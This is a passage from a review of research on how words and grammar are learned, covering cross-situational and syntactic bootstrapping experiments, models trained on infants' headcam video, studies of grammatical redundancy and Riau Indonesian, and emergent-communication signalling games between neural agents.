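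More scenes helped on average, but they also misled people. For 18 of the 24 verbs in the first study, the most popular final guess was wrong. "Look" made up 14.8% of the wrong verb guesses, and it became more common from beep to beep, as "toy" did among the nouns. A mother and a toddler at play are nearly always looking at something, so "look" fits almost every scene. Comparing scenes rules out guesses that are too narrow but leaves those that are too broad, which is a practical form of Quine's problem.

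Gillette and colleagues next measured what language adds. They gave six groups of 20 students different information about the same utterances and asked each group to identify 24 common verbs.

| What the students received | Verbs identified |
|---|---|
| Silent video | 7.7% |
| The nouns from each sentence, in alphabetical order | 16.5% |
| Silent video and the noun lists | 29% |
| Sentences with nonsense nouns and verbs, but real word order, endings and small words | 51.7% |
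| Sentences with real nouns and a nonsense verb | 75% |
| The same sentences and the video | 90.4% |

The video score is lower than in the first experiment because the clips were much shorter and showed less of what was going on. Even with the video, people could not identify most verbs from an alphabetical list of nouns, which is a bag of words without the verb. Putting the nouns back in their places among the endings and small words raised the score to 75% without any video.

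The students in the fourth row had neither a scene nor any meaningful nouns or verbs, but they could still use a frame such as "Did he plim that the dorb is fendy?" In English, "plim" must mean something like "know", "think" or "say" here, because verbs such as "eat" and "throw" do not take a clause with "that". From frames, students identified verbs of perception and thought, such as "see", "want" and "know", 90% of the time, and other verbs 40% of the time. Frames therefore helped most with the verbs that students could not identify from video.

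All these students already spoke English, so their scores are limited evidence about infants. The students only had to recall the word "think", which an infant still has to learn. The 51.7% measures how well people who have mastered English frames can identify words from them, and a beginner could not use the frames at all.

Using adults did help test a popular explanation, due to the psychologist Dedre Gentner, that children learn nouns before verbs because verbs express harder concepts. The students already had all the concepts and still showed the same pattern, so a lack of information is enough to produce it. Infants may also have difficulty with the concepts, as Gillette and colleagues accept.

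There is some evidence that the findings extend to children. Twelve preschoolers who did a short version of the task for Medina and colleagues were right 53% of the time on the videos that adults found informative and 22% of the time on the others. The evidence that children can combine information across scenes is mixed. According to Chen and colleagues, young children often fail when asked to point to the answer, but often succeed when experimenters measure where they look.

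Another objection is that the early videos showed the room from a bystander's position. Chen and colleagues therefore used cameras on toddlers' heads and took six five-second clips for each of 11 concrete verbs, such as "shake", "stack" and "turn". Adults identified 23% of the verbs from the silent clips and 54% when they also heard the rest of the sentence. When participants saw all six clips for a verb in a row, and knew that the clips shared a verb, the scores rose to 33% and 71%. So people can combine evidence about verbs across real scenes, at least if someone sorts the scenes for them. Even then, silent viewers of "turn" ended up split between "turn" and "twist".

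People still needed language when they saw scenes from the child's viewpoint. But Chen and colleagues restored whole sentences, so their result doesn't show how much of the help came from grammar and how much came from neighbouring words. In "it can shake its tail", for example, the word "tail" is a strong clue by itself.

### Chase and flee

Some verbs can't be learned from scenes alone, no matter how many the learner sees. When a dog runs after a cat, the dog is chasing and the cat is fleeing. A learner who counted words and events over a thousand such scenes would have the same counts for both verbs. "Give" and "get" pose the same problem, since when one person gives something, another person usually gets it.

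A sentence can show which part of a scene a new verb describes. If a learner watches a dog chase a cat and hears "the dog is blicking the cat", then "blick" probably means "chase". If she hears "the cat is blicking the dog", it probably means "flee". The two sentences contain the same words, so to tell them apart she has to know both nouns and that English puts the subject first. Using sentence structure to learn what a verb means is called syntactic bootstrapping.

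Children start using sentence structure early. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which children of 19 and 21 months heard "she is gorping her" while viewing two scenes. They tended to look more at a woman turning another woman on a swivel chair than at a woman bouncing alone on a ball. The children could have made that choice from the number of nouns and pronouns alone, without understanding word order. Word order was essential in work that Gillette and colleagues cite, where 17-month-olds looked at different pictures for "Big Bird is tickling Cookie Monster" and "Cookie Monster is tickling Big Bird."

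Sentence structure alone can't fully identify a verb's meaning either. "Freeze" and "burn" fit the same syntactic frames, which only narrow a verb to a family of meanings. To tell the two apart, a learner needs the scene, such as the sight of ice or smoke, or the nouns in the sentence.

Semantic bootstrapping, a theory associated with Jane Grimshaw and Steven Pinker, holds that children first work out some meanings from scenes and then use them to discover the grammar. A child who knows "dog", "cat" and "chase", and hears "the dog chases the cat" while watching it happen, can infer that English names the chaser first. Combining this theory with syntactic bootstrapping looks circular, since the child would need grammar to learn verbs and verbs to learn grammar. Pinker raised this objection against the syntactic theory.

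Gillette and colleagues answer that children can start with concrete nouns, which they can learn from scenes alone. Knowing a few nouns helps even before the child knows any word order. "John is gorping" names one participant, so "gorp" is more likely to mean "sneeze" than "kick". Subjects also tend to be animate, so the child can work out where the language puts its subjects from where words for people and animals appear in sentences. The child can then use this grammar to begin learning "chase" and "flee", and eventually "think". On this view, semantic bootstrapping is roughly right about how children begin, and syntactic bootstrapping about how they continue.

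The order in which children learn words fits this account. Names for objects make up almost half of their earliest vocabulary, while verbs are nearly absent and start to appear at about the time children begin to combine words. But this is a correlation, and general mental growth could cause both changes.

### Models trained on a child's view

A neural network can stand in for a learner who starts without a language. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues published a test in *Science* that used such a network and 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head. The video came from a project called SAYCam, which recorded the child for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 30 months, according to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025).

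Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, explain how the model works. One network turns a video frame into a vector, a list of numbers, and another does the same for what an adult said at that moment. Training pulls the vectors of a matching frame and utterance together and pushes mismatched ones apart. If vᵢ is the vector for frame i, uⱼ the vector for utterance j, and τ a constant, the penalty for frame i is

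−log [ exp(vᵢ·uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·uⱼ/τ) ]

The penalty is small when the frame is closer to its own utterance than to the others. A word that keeps occurring with balls ends up near pictures of balls, much as "fep" ended up with the cup. The original model represented an utterance by averaging the vectors of its words, so word order made no difference.

The test gave the model a word and four frames, one of which showed what the word named. The model did well on 22 categories from the child's own recordings and modestly on 64 categories of pictures from elsewhere. This showed that one child's experience contains enough information for a fairly general learner to link some words to what they name. It is much weaker evidence about how the child makes those links. The model received written words, already separated, while an infant has to find them in a stream of sound. The model also received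 only still frames, in which turning something looks much like holding it.

Vong and Lake extended the work to about 500 hours of video from all three SAYCam children, training a separate model for each child. Every model learned to match words with referents, so the first result was not specific to one household. Vong and Lake also tried language networks that could use word order, but these made only a modest difference. This is unsurprising because the test words were mostly nouns, such as "ball", "banana" and "kitchen", which the human experiments had found depended least on grammar.

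Results from a larger dataset are much less encouraging. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained models on BabyView, which has 863 hours of video from 31 children. They tested nouns, adjectives and eight grammatical constructions, using words from each model's training vocabulary. On tests where guessing gives 50%, a model that matches images with text scored 53.6% and one that generates captions scored 50.5%. The same designs trained on a similar amount of captioned photographs scored 66.5% and 61.9%.

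Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to how rarely parents talk about what the child is looking at. They used an existing image-and-text model to score how well words matched pictures, compared with randomly shuffled pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the captioned photographs scored 0.916 and BabyView 0.012. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) also found that matches are sparse.

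To test the explanation, Lin and colleagues deliberately mismatched some of the captions. The matching model still scored 61.2% with three quarters of the captions shuffled, as one would expect of a learner that averages over many scenes, but it fell to chance when all of them were shuffled. Mismatch therefore harms learning, but BabyView also differs from the photographs in ways the experiment did not test, such as its cluttered views and shorter utterances.

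The near-chance scores are compatible with the earlier success because the tests differ. Vong and Lake tested common categories, mostly on frames from the children's own recordings, whereas Lin and colleagues included rarer words, grammar and cartoon images. Still, the low scores make it harder to argue that counting over enough ordinary scenes will teach a language.

Infants have help that these models lacked. Lin and colleagues list gaze and pointing, memory for things mentioned earlier, and the effects of one's own actions. Agents in simulated rooms can also learn from the effects of their actions. *Objects Before Words* (2026) makes a smaller change, keeping Vong's matching procedure but adding a few neighbouring frames in which software outlines and tracks separate objects. The extra frames are meant to catch objects that come into view shortly before or after a parent names them, and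 the outlines are meant to pick out objects that fill only a corner of the picture.

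## What people understand without grammar

Fluent adults already know what the words mean, so researchers can remove the grammar and test how much the adults still understand. In a study by Gillette and colleagues, students could rarely work out a missing verb from an alphabetical list of the nouns around it. When people have both the nouns and the verb, they can usually tell who did what to whom.

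### Finding the doer

Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) measured how often people can tell which noun is doing the action without grammatical cues, in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*. They took sentences with a subject, a verb and an object from collections of ordinary text and kept only the three main words, with the verb first and the nouns in random order. "The dog chewed the bone", for example, would become "chewed", "bone" and "dog". They also removed any endings that could reveal the subject. Participants clicked on the noun they thought was doing the action, so guessing would be right half the time.

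The team recruited 484 participants and analysed the answers of the 408 who passed basic checks. They compared English, which relies mainly on word order to show who did what, with Russian, which relies on noun endings and agreement. In four versions of the English experiment, participants picked the subject 88% to 90% of the time. Russian speakers did so 87% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant.

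The errors clustered in a minority of sentences. In three of the four English versions, at least half the sentences misled nobody, and about 5% misled most of the people who saw them.

Mahowald and colleagues conclude that grammar is necessary for showing who did what in at most 10% to 15% of such sentences. That may be a little low, because someone who guesses picks the right noun half the time. If participants knew the answer for 78% of sentences and guessed the rest, they would score 89%. The results for individual sentences also suggest a higher figure, since between 15% and 21% of the English sentences had an accuracy of 80% or less. But some "errors" are debatable. For "shops have owners", the answer "owners" was counted as wrong, even though neither noun is doing anything.

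### The sentences that need grammar

Whether the nouns named living things made a large difference. The table gives the four combinations in the English materials, from easiest to hardest.

| Subject | Object | Example | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animate | Inanimate | "guys cooked food" | 40% |
| Inanimate | Inanimate | "camera requires reboot" | 48% |
| Animate | Animate | "Petrarch meets Laura" | 8% |
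| Inanimate | Animate | "shops have owners" | 4% |

"Petrarch meets Laura" is reversible, because Laura could just as well meet Petrarch. The hearer needs grammar to know who meets whom. In a sentence like "the man bit the dog", the words alone suggest that the dog bit the man, so the hearer has to follow the grammar against expectation.

Mahowald and colleagues call their accuracies approximate lower bounds, because participants had less to go on than a normal hearer. They saw no adjectives, no other parts of the sentence and no earlier conversation. The experiment also left out sentences with pronouns, which made up about 85% of the English transitive sentences. Many pronouns show their role by their form, as "I" and "me" do. In a sample of the excluded sentences, 66% had a pronoun that settled the matter. If people could guess the rest as well as they guessed the nouns, the proportion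 of English sentences in which word order is redundant would be

0.15 × 0.88 + 0.85 × (0.66 + 0.34 × 0.88) ≈ 0.95

A similar calculation for Russian, with the noun endings left in, gives about 98%. Both figures assume the hearer can use case marking, so they measure how often a hearer could do without word order, not without grammar altogether.

The team then trained neural networks to make the same choice in 30 languages from eight families. Each network received the three words as vectors and predicted which noun was the subject. Median accuracy was 87%, ranging from 65% for a collection of Chinese texts to 99% for Hungarian. This time, however, the words kept their endings, which can reveal the subject in some languages. Accuracy averaged 89% for languages with case marking and 82% for those without it, so 82% is the better estimate of what a network can learn from word meanings alone.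 It is also a lower bound, since a different network might score higher. Mahowald and colleagues suspect, for instance, that their word vectors were poorly suited to Chinese characters.

These figures don't measure how redundant grammar is in general. Mahowald and colleagues point out that reassembling a long sentence, with its prepositional phrases and subordinate clauses, would be harder than telling one subject from one object. The experimenters had also picked out the verb and the two main nouns, which a listener given every word of a long sentence in random order would have to do herself.

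The study's sentences also came from text, and instructions may differ from text. In "Put the pyramid on the block," both objects are inanimate and could easily swap places. The study did not cover sentences of this form because the second noun follows a preposition. Reversible pairs could be much more common in a room full of blocks than in ordinary text.

An average over ordinary sentences can therefore hide a complete failure to use grammar. Mahowald and colleagues suggest that this is one reason neural language models trained on scrambled text lose only a few percentage points on many tests.

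### Codes people invent for a known context

Signal autonomy is how well a hearer can understand a signal without its context. For example, "July 5th 2016" is more autonomous than "tomorrow". The English and Russian speakers used languages they already knew, but other experiments have tested how autonomous people make their signals when they have to invent a code.

In *Languages adapt to their contextual niche*, Winters, Kirby and Smith (2014) gave pairs of students random names for eight pictures, four of blobs and four of stars, each with a unique detail. The students then took turns naming one of two pictures for a partner who could see both. The names they used became the training material for a second pair, whose names went to a third. There were 12 such chains, divided among three kinds of context.

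In some chains, the two pictures always differed in shape, so a name only had to distinguish blobs from stars. *Context, Cognition and Communication in Language* (Winters, 2016), the thesis that reprints the study, shows a chain whose third pair often used "pugu" for any blob and "heha" for any star. In other chains, the two pictures always had the same shape, so naming the shape did not help tell them apart. Players gave each picture its own name, such as "gugu" or "kapa", and mostly did not mark the shape. When the pictures shared a shape on some trials and differed on others, the names marked both the shape and the individual picture. In one of these chains, the names for the stars all began with "h" and ended in "pa", with a different vowel in between for each star.

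By the third pair, communication was nearly perfect in all three contexts, although "pugu" on its own could mean any of four pictures. But the codes were not always as simple as the context allowed. When shape always differed, all the blobs could have shared one name and all the stars another, but the names within a shape differed by an average of 0.62 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). This was partly because players used several names, such as "pugu" and "pogo", interchangeably for any blob. One chain also kept a separate name for each picture, which worked just as well.

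The person choosing the name in these games always saw both pictures. Winters, Kirby and Smith (2018), in *Contextual predictability shapes signal autonomy*, also tested what happens when that person cannot see the context. They used 60 pairs of students and 16 pictures, which combined four shapes with four colours. Each pair learned names for only four pictures, which all differed in both shape and colour, so a name could stand for either the shape or the colour. One student then described all 16 pictures to the other, who had to pick each one out of four.

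For half the pairs, the four pictures always differed in shape and shared a colour. For the rest, the pictures differed only in shape on half the trials and only in colour on the other half. Within each group, half the senders saw all four pictures and half saw only the target. A code that names only the shape needs four signals, while a fully autonomous code needs 16.

When shape always mattered, senders who could see the choices used close to the minimum of four signals and left out colour. Many of those who saw only the target began with codes that relied less on context, then simplified them as they learned which signals worked. One sender ended up using "kinumus" for the grey, red and yellow blobs but still used "kim" for the blue one.

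When the relevant feature varied and senders saw only the target, they used roughly 16 signals and usually named both features. In one code, "megeha" combined "mege" (blob) with "ha" (blue).

The remaining group is the most surprising. Its senders could see on every trial whether shape or colour mattered, so by the entropy argument they needed to name only that feature, but they too used roughly 16 signals on average. One sender began by calling any blob "memuno" when only shape mattered, but ended up adding the colour to the names of nearly all the blobs, even when all four pictures had the same colour. No pair adopted the smallest possible code, which would have reused the four original names for shapes on some trials and colours on others. Winters and colleagues suggest that naming both features saves the players from keeping track of which kind of trial they are on.

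One sender in this group did drop the unnecessary feature, and also developed a word-order rule. "Mopola" meant a rectangle when it came first and blue when it came last, so "kewu mopola" was a blue blob and "mopola kewu" was a rectangle of another colour. When only shape mattered, the sender used just the first word, and the receiver did not need the rule.

The students typed invented words about a handful of pictures, and they might have adapted more readily to changing contexts in their native language. Winters and colleagues also found that senders with different starting assumptions could develop very different codes in the same context. They therefore don't expect real languages to correspond closely to how predictable their speakers' contexts are.

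### Riau Indonesian

Some linguists think that some natural languages leave much more to context than English does. In *Isolating-Monocategorial-Associational Language*, Gil (2017) makes this case for the everyday Indonesian of Riau, in east-central Sumatra. "Ayam" means "chicken" and "makan" means "eat". According to Gil, "ayam makan" can mean that the chicken is eating or, in the right context, that someone is eating the chicken or eating with it. It can also mean "the chicken that is eating" or "where the chicken is eating". The words don't show number, tense or who is doing what, and speakers can also say "makan ayam".

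Gil's explanation is a single rule, which he calls the association operator. It combines the two words into

A(EAT, CHICKEN) = "entity associated with eating and with chicken"

He regards this as one vague meaning that the situation makes more precise, rather than a list of separate meanings. He compares it to road signs. An arrow next to a bicycle usually marks a cycle lane, but he once saw a similar pair of signs pointing to a bicycle shop.

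On this analysis, a two-word sentence is close to a bag of words. Longer sentences have more structure because their words form groups, which combine into larger groups. Riau Indonesian would then have nested phrases, the top level of the ladder of structure, but rely much less than English on word order and grammatical marking.

Gil qualifies the claim. The language has a few prefixes and a small class of grammatical words, and its speakers have preferences about word order, such as putting the main word of a phrase first. Word order gives the hearer some evidence even in his main example, because when "ayam" comes first in a sentence about eating, the chicken is more naturally the eater than the meal.

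In *Re: Gil & Boroditsky: Indonesian Linguistics*, a post to an online discussion list for linguists, a speaker of Indonesian from Medan, about 300 km from Riau, disputed the range of readings and considered "the chicken is eating" the most likely meaning. This is weak evidence against Gil, since it comes from one speaker of another dialect, and Gil accepts that some readings come to mind more easily than others.

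More seriously, a list of possible translations doesn't show how often listeners have to choose between them. Chickens both eat and get eaten, so "ayam makan" is unusually ambiguous. Mahowald and colleagues' results suggest that most combinations of a verb and two nouns would be easy to interpret even in a language that never marked who did what to whom.

Some have proposed that Riau Indonesian is simple because it formed recently through creolisation, in which contact between languages produces a new one. If so, its simplicity might be a passing stage rather than a stable way for a language to work. Gil, in *Dual heritage*, rejects this explanation and traces the language's lack of word endings back through Malay and older languages of the region.

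### A hierarchy of grammatical complexity

In 2014, the linguists Ray Jackendoff and Eva Wittenberg cited Riau Indonesian when they proposed a hierarchy of grammatical complexity. The basic levels of the hierarchy differ in how speakers may combine words. The examples here use English words without English grammar.

| Grammar | What an utterance may contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-word | A single word | "chicken" |
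| Two-word | Up to two words | "chicken eat" |
| Concatenation | Any number of words in a string | "chicken eat rice yard" |
| Simple phrase | Words and phrases, where a phrase contains only words | "[brown chicken] eat rice" |
| Recursive phrase | Phrases that can contain other phrases | "[[brother friend] chicken] eat rice" |

*Linear grammar as a possible stepping-stone in the evolution of language*, by Jackendoff and Wittenberg, uses the term "linear grammar" for a language that has no syntax or word endings and links meaning directly to sound. Such a language can still have word-order conventions based on meaning, such as always naming the doer first, which doesn't require the notion of a grammatical subject. More complex grammars add parts of speech, word endings and roles such as subject and object.

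*What Can You Say without Syntax?*, Jackendoff's talk abstract, gives early child language and stages of adult second-language learning as examples of linear grammar. These cases show that people can communicate with very little structure. But toddlers and beginners often talk to fluent, patient partners about things close at hand, and they usually go on to learn more grammar.

Riau Indonesian is a poor example of the lower levels. In *Hierarchical syntactic structure in Malay/Indonesian* (2024), Gil explains that his earlier work concentrated on short combinations such as "ayam makan". He says speakers can keep adding relative clauses to a sentence indefinitely, so the language is recursive, like English. Riau Indonesian is still evidence that a full language can work with few parts of speech and little marking, but not that a language can do without nested phrases.

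### Why languages keep redundant grammar

Mahowald and colleagues discuss several reasons why languages might mark who did what in every sentence, even if hearers can usually work it out from the words alone.

Grammar can help protect against noise. If a listener misses the verb in "the dog chewed the bone", word order still suggests that the dog did something to the bone. Word meanings can also make up for faulty grammar. People who hear "the bone chewed the dog" sometimes assume the speaker made a slip and meant that the dog chewed the bone.

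Redundancy may also make a language easier to learn, as Tal and Arnon argue, although the evidence from artificial languages is mixed. Fixed word order could help speakers too by leaving them with fewer decisions. People take longer to name an object that has several common names, such as "couch" and "sofa", than one with a single name. Speakers who could put words in any order might be slower for the same reason.

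The remaining reason is that people sometimes need to say what the hearer would not expect. Mahowald and colleagues argue that word order can do this only if speakers also follow it when it is redundant. Suppose a hearer thinks that dogs bite men 20 times as often as men bite dogs, and that speakers put the doer first 70% of the time. When she hears "man bit dog", the odds that the dog did the biting are

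(20 × 0.3) : (1 × 0.7) ≈ 8.6 : 1

A hearer who relies only on the meanings of the words and her expectations about the world will almost certainly misunderstand a speaker who means that the man bit the dog. If she also uses word order, and speakers put the doer first 99% of the time, the odds become about 5 to 1 that the man did it. Word order is reliable enough to overrule her expectations because speakers also follow it in the many sentences she could have understood without it.

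Case marking doesn't need to be so consistent, because speakers can add a marker only where a hearer might go wrong. Spanish speakers put "a" before an object that is a specific person but not before most other objects. People are the objects a hearer is most likely to mistake for the doer.

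## Signalling games between artificial agents

The students who invented codes for Winters and colleagues already spoke a language, which may have influenced their codes. Artificial agents can start without any language, and researchers can control exactly what each agent sees and the penalty for sending each signal.

### The Lewis game and its variants

Most of these simulations descend from a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver, who can't observe the state, responds with an act. Both get a reward if the act suits the state. The signals mean nothing at the start, so the players have to settle on meanings by trial and error.

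*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) uses urns to explain a simple way to learn the game. The sender has an urn for each state, filled with balls that name signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, filled with balls that name acts. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal named on it. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the act named on it. After a success, both add another ball of the kind they drew. If the sender's urn started with one ball for each of two signals, a single success raises the chance of repeating that signal in that state from 1/2 to 2/3. Early luck therefore decides which signal ends up with which meaning. With more states, the players can also get stuck in "partial pooling", where several states share a signal.

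In a reconstruction game, the receiver has only the signal and must work out what the sender saw. In a discrimination game, the receiver also sees the target among a few distractors and must pick it out. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) treats the two games as ends of a scale, since discrimination becomes reconstruction once the candidates include every possible object. *Inductive Bias and Language Expressivity in Emergent Communication* (2020) found that codes from reconstruction games carried over better to other games, perhaps because discrimination lets agents leave more out of their signals.

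### A sender who can see the choices

Główka, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi used the discrimination variant in *Context-dependent communication under environmental constraints* to find out when agents start to rely on context. Their world has nine objects, one for each combination of three shapes and three colours. In each round, the program picks three objects at random and makes one the target. The sender's signal is a string of ten on–off symbols, so there are far more possible signals than objects.

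The researchers distinguish three cases. Neither player may have information about the context, only the sender may have it, or both may. Even a receiver without this information can choose only an object that is present. A selection function expresses this limit. If C is the set of objects present and z is a score for how well an object fits the signal, the probability of choosing object r is

P(r) = exp(z_r) / Σ exp(z_j), summed over the objects j in C, if r is in C, and 0 otherwise

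Suppose a receiver scores how well each object fits a signal, giving red circles and yellow squares a 3 and everything else a 0. If a red circle and two triangles are on the table, the receiver picks the circle 91% of the time. If a yellow square replaces one of the triangles, this falls to 49%. The receiver scores each kind of object the same way in both cases, and it never compares the objects to work out what the sender meant.

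Główka and colleagues paired this receiver with two kinds of sender. A target-only sender sees just the target. A target-in-context sender also sees the other two objects and can compare the target with each of them. They did not simulate a receiver that interprets signals in context. Training adjusted both players' networks to maximise

fitness = accuracy − penalty × vocabulary size

The vocabulary figure is an index of how varied the sender's use of the ten symbols is, rather than a count of words. The table gives averages over ten runs. Its last column shows how often someone who knew the code, but not which objects were present, could guess the target.

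| Sender | Penalty | Vocabulary size | Accuracy | Best guess from the signal alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-only | 0 | 4.25 | 100% | 100% |
| Target-in-context | 0 | 4.38 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Target-only | 0.05 | 2.55 | 99.9% | 100% |
| Target-in-context | 0.05 | 2.09 | 97.3% | 84.3% |
| Target-only | 0.1 | 1.94 | 93.7% | 77.6% |
| Target-in-context | 0.1 | 1.44 | 88.9% | 49.0% |

Without a penalty, neither sender developed an ambiguous code, so seeing the context was not enough to make the agents rely on it. The target-in-context sender often used several signals for one object, but each signal still identified a single object.

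With the higher penalty, even the target-only sender's signals became ambiguous. Its results fit a code with seven signals for nine objects, in which two pairs of objects share a signal. Someone who saw only the signals would be right 7/9 of the time, or 78%. The receiver also sees the context, and when the target shares its signal with another object, that object is absent in three rounds out of four. In the fourth, the receiver can guess between the two. This gives an overall accuracy of 94%, close to the observed 93.7%. The random contexts made most of the ambiguity harmless, although the sender had no access to them.

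In nine of the ten runs, four signals made up more than 99% of those the target-in-context sender sent. The signal alone would have identified the target about half the time, but the receiver was right 88.9% of the time. By the same kind of counting, a sender that couldn't see the table would reach at most 84% with four signals. Most of the improvement over the signal alone therefore came from the limit on the receiver's choices, and the sender's view of the context added about five percentage points.

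The sender gained those points by changing its signal when a distractor might cause confusion. In one run, it normally used one signal for a yellow triangle, but it used a different signal about half the time when a green triangle was also present. The receiver took another signal to mean a green triangle, a green circle or a yellow triangle. It chose correctly when only one of these was present. When the green circle and yellow triangle were both present, it always chose the yellow triangle, but it could not reliably choose between the green triangle and the green circle.

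The main result is that a sender can exploit the limits on a receiver's choices even if the receiver can't interpret signals in context. If a lawnmower is the only cutting tool within a helper's reach, a speaker can say "we need to cut it" without worrying that the helper will fetch a cake knife. By contrast, accounts of ambiguity, including the entropy argument, usually attribute disambiguation to the hearer's inference.

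The advantage was limited, though. Training maximised fitness, which at the higher penalty was 0.744 for the target-in-context sender and 0.743 for the target-only sender. Seeing the context led to a smaller vocabulary and more mistakes. Ambiguity also appeared only when the model included an explicit penalty on vocabulary. *The evolution of ambiguity in sender—receiver signaling games* analyses a different game, with outside cues about what the sender knows, and finds that ambiguous codes can work perfectly and are as likely to emerge as unambiguous ones.

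### Ambiguity without a benefit

Agents can also end up with an ambiguous code because they failed to find a better one. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 363 concepts, such as "cat" and "sofa", each described by attributes like having a tail. The sender saw only the target, and the receiver had to pick it out of five objects. With messages of at most two symbols, the agents used 31 different messages, about one for every 12 concepts, and the receiver was right 92% of the time.

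This ambiguity resembles the efficient ambiguity that Piantadosi and colleagues described, but Lazaridou and colleagues had given their agents no reason to economise. The agents also had plenty of messages available, since an alphabet of 100 symbols allows about 10,000 two-symbol messages. Lazaridou and colleagues suspected that a better code was hard to find by trial and error, and that ambiguous codes are common and work well enough for agents to get stuck using them.

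If 31 messages divide the concepts evenly, there is only about an 11% chance that any of the four distractors shares the target's message, and even then the receiver can guess. Such a code could therefore reach about 94% accuracy, which leaves little reward for improving it. When the researchers allowed messages of up to five symbols, the agents used 293 messages and reached 98.2%. With up to ten symbols, they used 355 and reached 98.5%. Their earlier use of only 31 messages was therefore not due to a preference for a small vocabulary.

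The choice of distractors also affected which concepts shared a message. With random distractors, similar concepts tended to share one. In another version, the distractors were things that often appear with the target in photographs, so a goat was more likely to appear with a sheep than with a bicycle. Concepts that shared a message were less alike in this version, presumably because the agents needed to tell goats from sheep. Early in training, these agents also reached up to 40% success, twice the chance rate, by guessing among the candidates that belonged together, so part of that success came from regularities in the scenes.

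In *Expressivity of Emergent Languages is a Trade-off between Contextual Complexity and Unpredictability*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2021) varied the number of candidates from 2 to 10,000. A larger set is more likely to contain an object very similar to the target, so the message has to be more precise. A smaller set changes more from one round to the next, so the sender can rely less on any one property to identify the target. To measure how much a code conveyed, they taught 90% of it to a new receiver and tested that receiver on the rest in games with different numbers of candidates.

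When each target kept the same distractors throughout training, codes from larger candidate sets carried over better. Codes from changing sets carried over better than codes from fixed sets of the same size. With 10,000 possible objects and changing sets, the best codes came from games with 1,000 to 5,000 candidates. This agrees with the finding in humans that unpredictable contexts lead to more autonomous signals.

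The number of distinct messages also depended on the loss function. It fell below 500 with the loss function used in earlier work. A contrastive loss, which compares each message with a whole batch of objects, left about 5,000 in the game with ten candidates. An ambiguous code can therefore result from the loss function as well as from the game.

Guo and colleagues were surprised to find more than 2,000 messages even in the game with two candidates. They calculated that 40 would be enough, because the objects had four properties with ten values each and any two objects differed in at least one. But 40 is enough only if the sender knows which property differs, and their sender saw only the target. With 40 messages, it would have to use the same message for some different objects, and the agents could succeed at most about 99% of the time, so some of the apparent redundancy was useful.

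### When the surroundings already suggest an answer

In all these games, the receiver has little information before the signal arrives. In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019), one agent sees a fruit and the other sees two tools, and they have to choose the better tool for that fruit. At each turn, an agent sends one of ten symbols or ends the game by picking a tool. For a peach, an axe is worse than a spoon but better than a hammer. Some tools are also more useful in general, which the agents can learn without communicating.

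Agents with no memory of earlier turns chose the better tool 84.8% of the time when they could not exchange messages, compared with 50% for guessing. Messages raised this to 96.9%, removing about four fifths of the errors. For agents with memory, messages raised the figure from 88.5% to 97.4%. These averages cover only the training runs that the researchers counted as successful.

Better results don't prove that agents communicate, because a message channel also adds parts to the network that may help it learn. Bouchacourt and Baroni therefore replaced an agent's message with others and measured how much its partner's next move changed. In 88% of games between agents without memory, each agent influenced the other. The messages also carried information about the objects. A classifier that read a whole conversation identified the fruit 37% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing from fruit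 frequencies.

Some agents found another way to communicate when the researchers blocked their messages. An agent with memory could keep the game going if the first tool had a round end, and its partner could use this continuation as a clue.

Each agent spoke one way and had learned to understand another, so the agents did not share a code in the way that people share a language. When the researchers made an agent play against a copy of itself, accuracy fell to 67%, well below that of agents playing without messages.

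### Larger groups and language models

In *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) report that adding a third agent can be enough to produce a shared code. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained larger groups in which every agent both speaks and listens, and listeners also learn to imitate the speaker's choice of word. The researchers found that a language is easier to learn when more of the group uses the same words for the same scenes.

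Their speakers choose words according to the context. For a target t and a word w, the agent calculates roughly

score(w) = fit(t, w) − the best fit between w and any distractor

If the target is a red cube next to a red ball, "red" scores near zero because it fits both, while "cube" scores well. But the researchers built the comparison between objects into the agents, so the game can't show how speakers might come to make it.

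Other recent studies use large language models as the players. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* compares five hand-designed memory systems, using a single model for both roles, and reports that the memory system changed the codes that emerged. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), models exchanged numbers while playing strategic games. The receivers' decisions varied with the numbers other models had sent, even when the numbers were not presented as communication, but random numbers had no effect.

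*Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) reports an experiment that paired 15 people with a language model and another 30 people with each other. Everyone first learned invented names, such as "watopo" and "pikuku", for 27 pictures, and could use only a limited set of letters, to prevent them from writing English. These games can show how a language model adapts or extends a code, but they are poor evidence about how communication could begin without a language, because the model has already learned from human text.

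### Structure in the codes

Główka and colleagues did not analyse whether parts of a signal had their own meanings. Lazaridou and colleagues tested for this by giving their agents 100 new concepts. Agents with two-symbol messages identified 74.2% of them while almost never producing a new message, because their broad categories were enough to separate most new targets from four distractors. Agents with ten-symbol messages scored 81.6%, and 98% of their messages were new. Receivers often understood these new messages, which suggests that the parts carried some meaning. However, accuracy was only 42.6% for objects with randomly combined attributes.

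Word order can emerge as well. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a code from a 2017 study by Serhii Havrylov and Ivan Titov in which the message for pizza was "5261 2250 5211". The first symbol stood for food, the second narrowed it to baked food and the third to pizza. In a 2017 study by Satwik Kottur and colleagues, agents had to communicate properties such as colour and shape. They developed a separate symbol for each value only when the researchers greatly restricted the number of symbols and removed one agent's memory. So agents don't necessarily develop a compositional code, even when the things they describe have clearly separate properties.

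### Comparing the codes with human language

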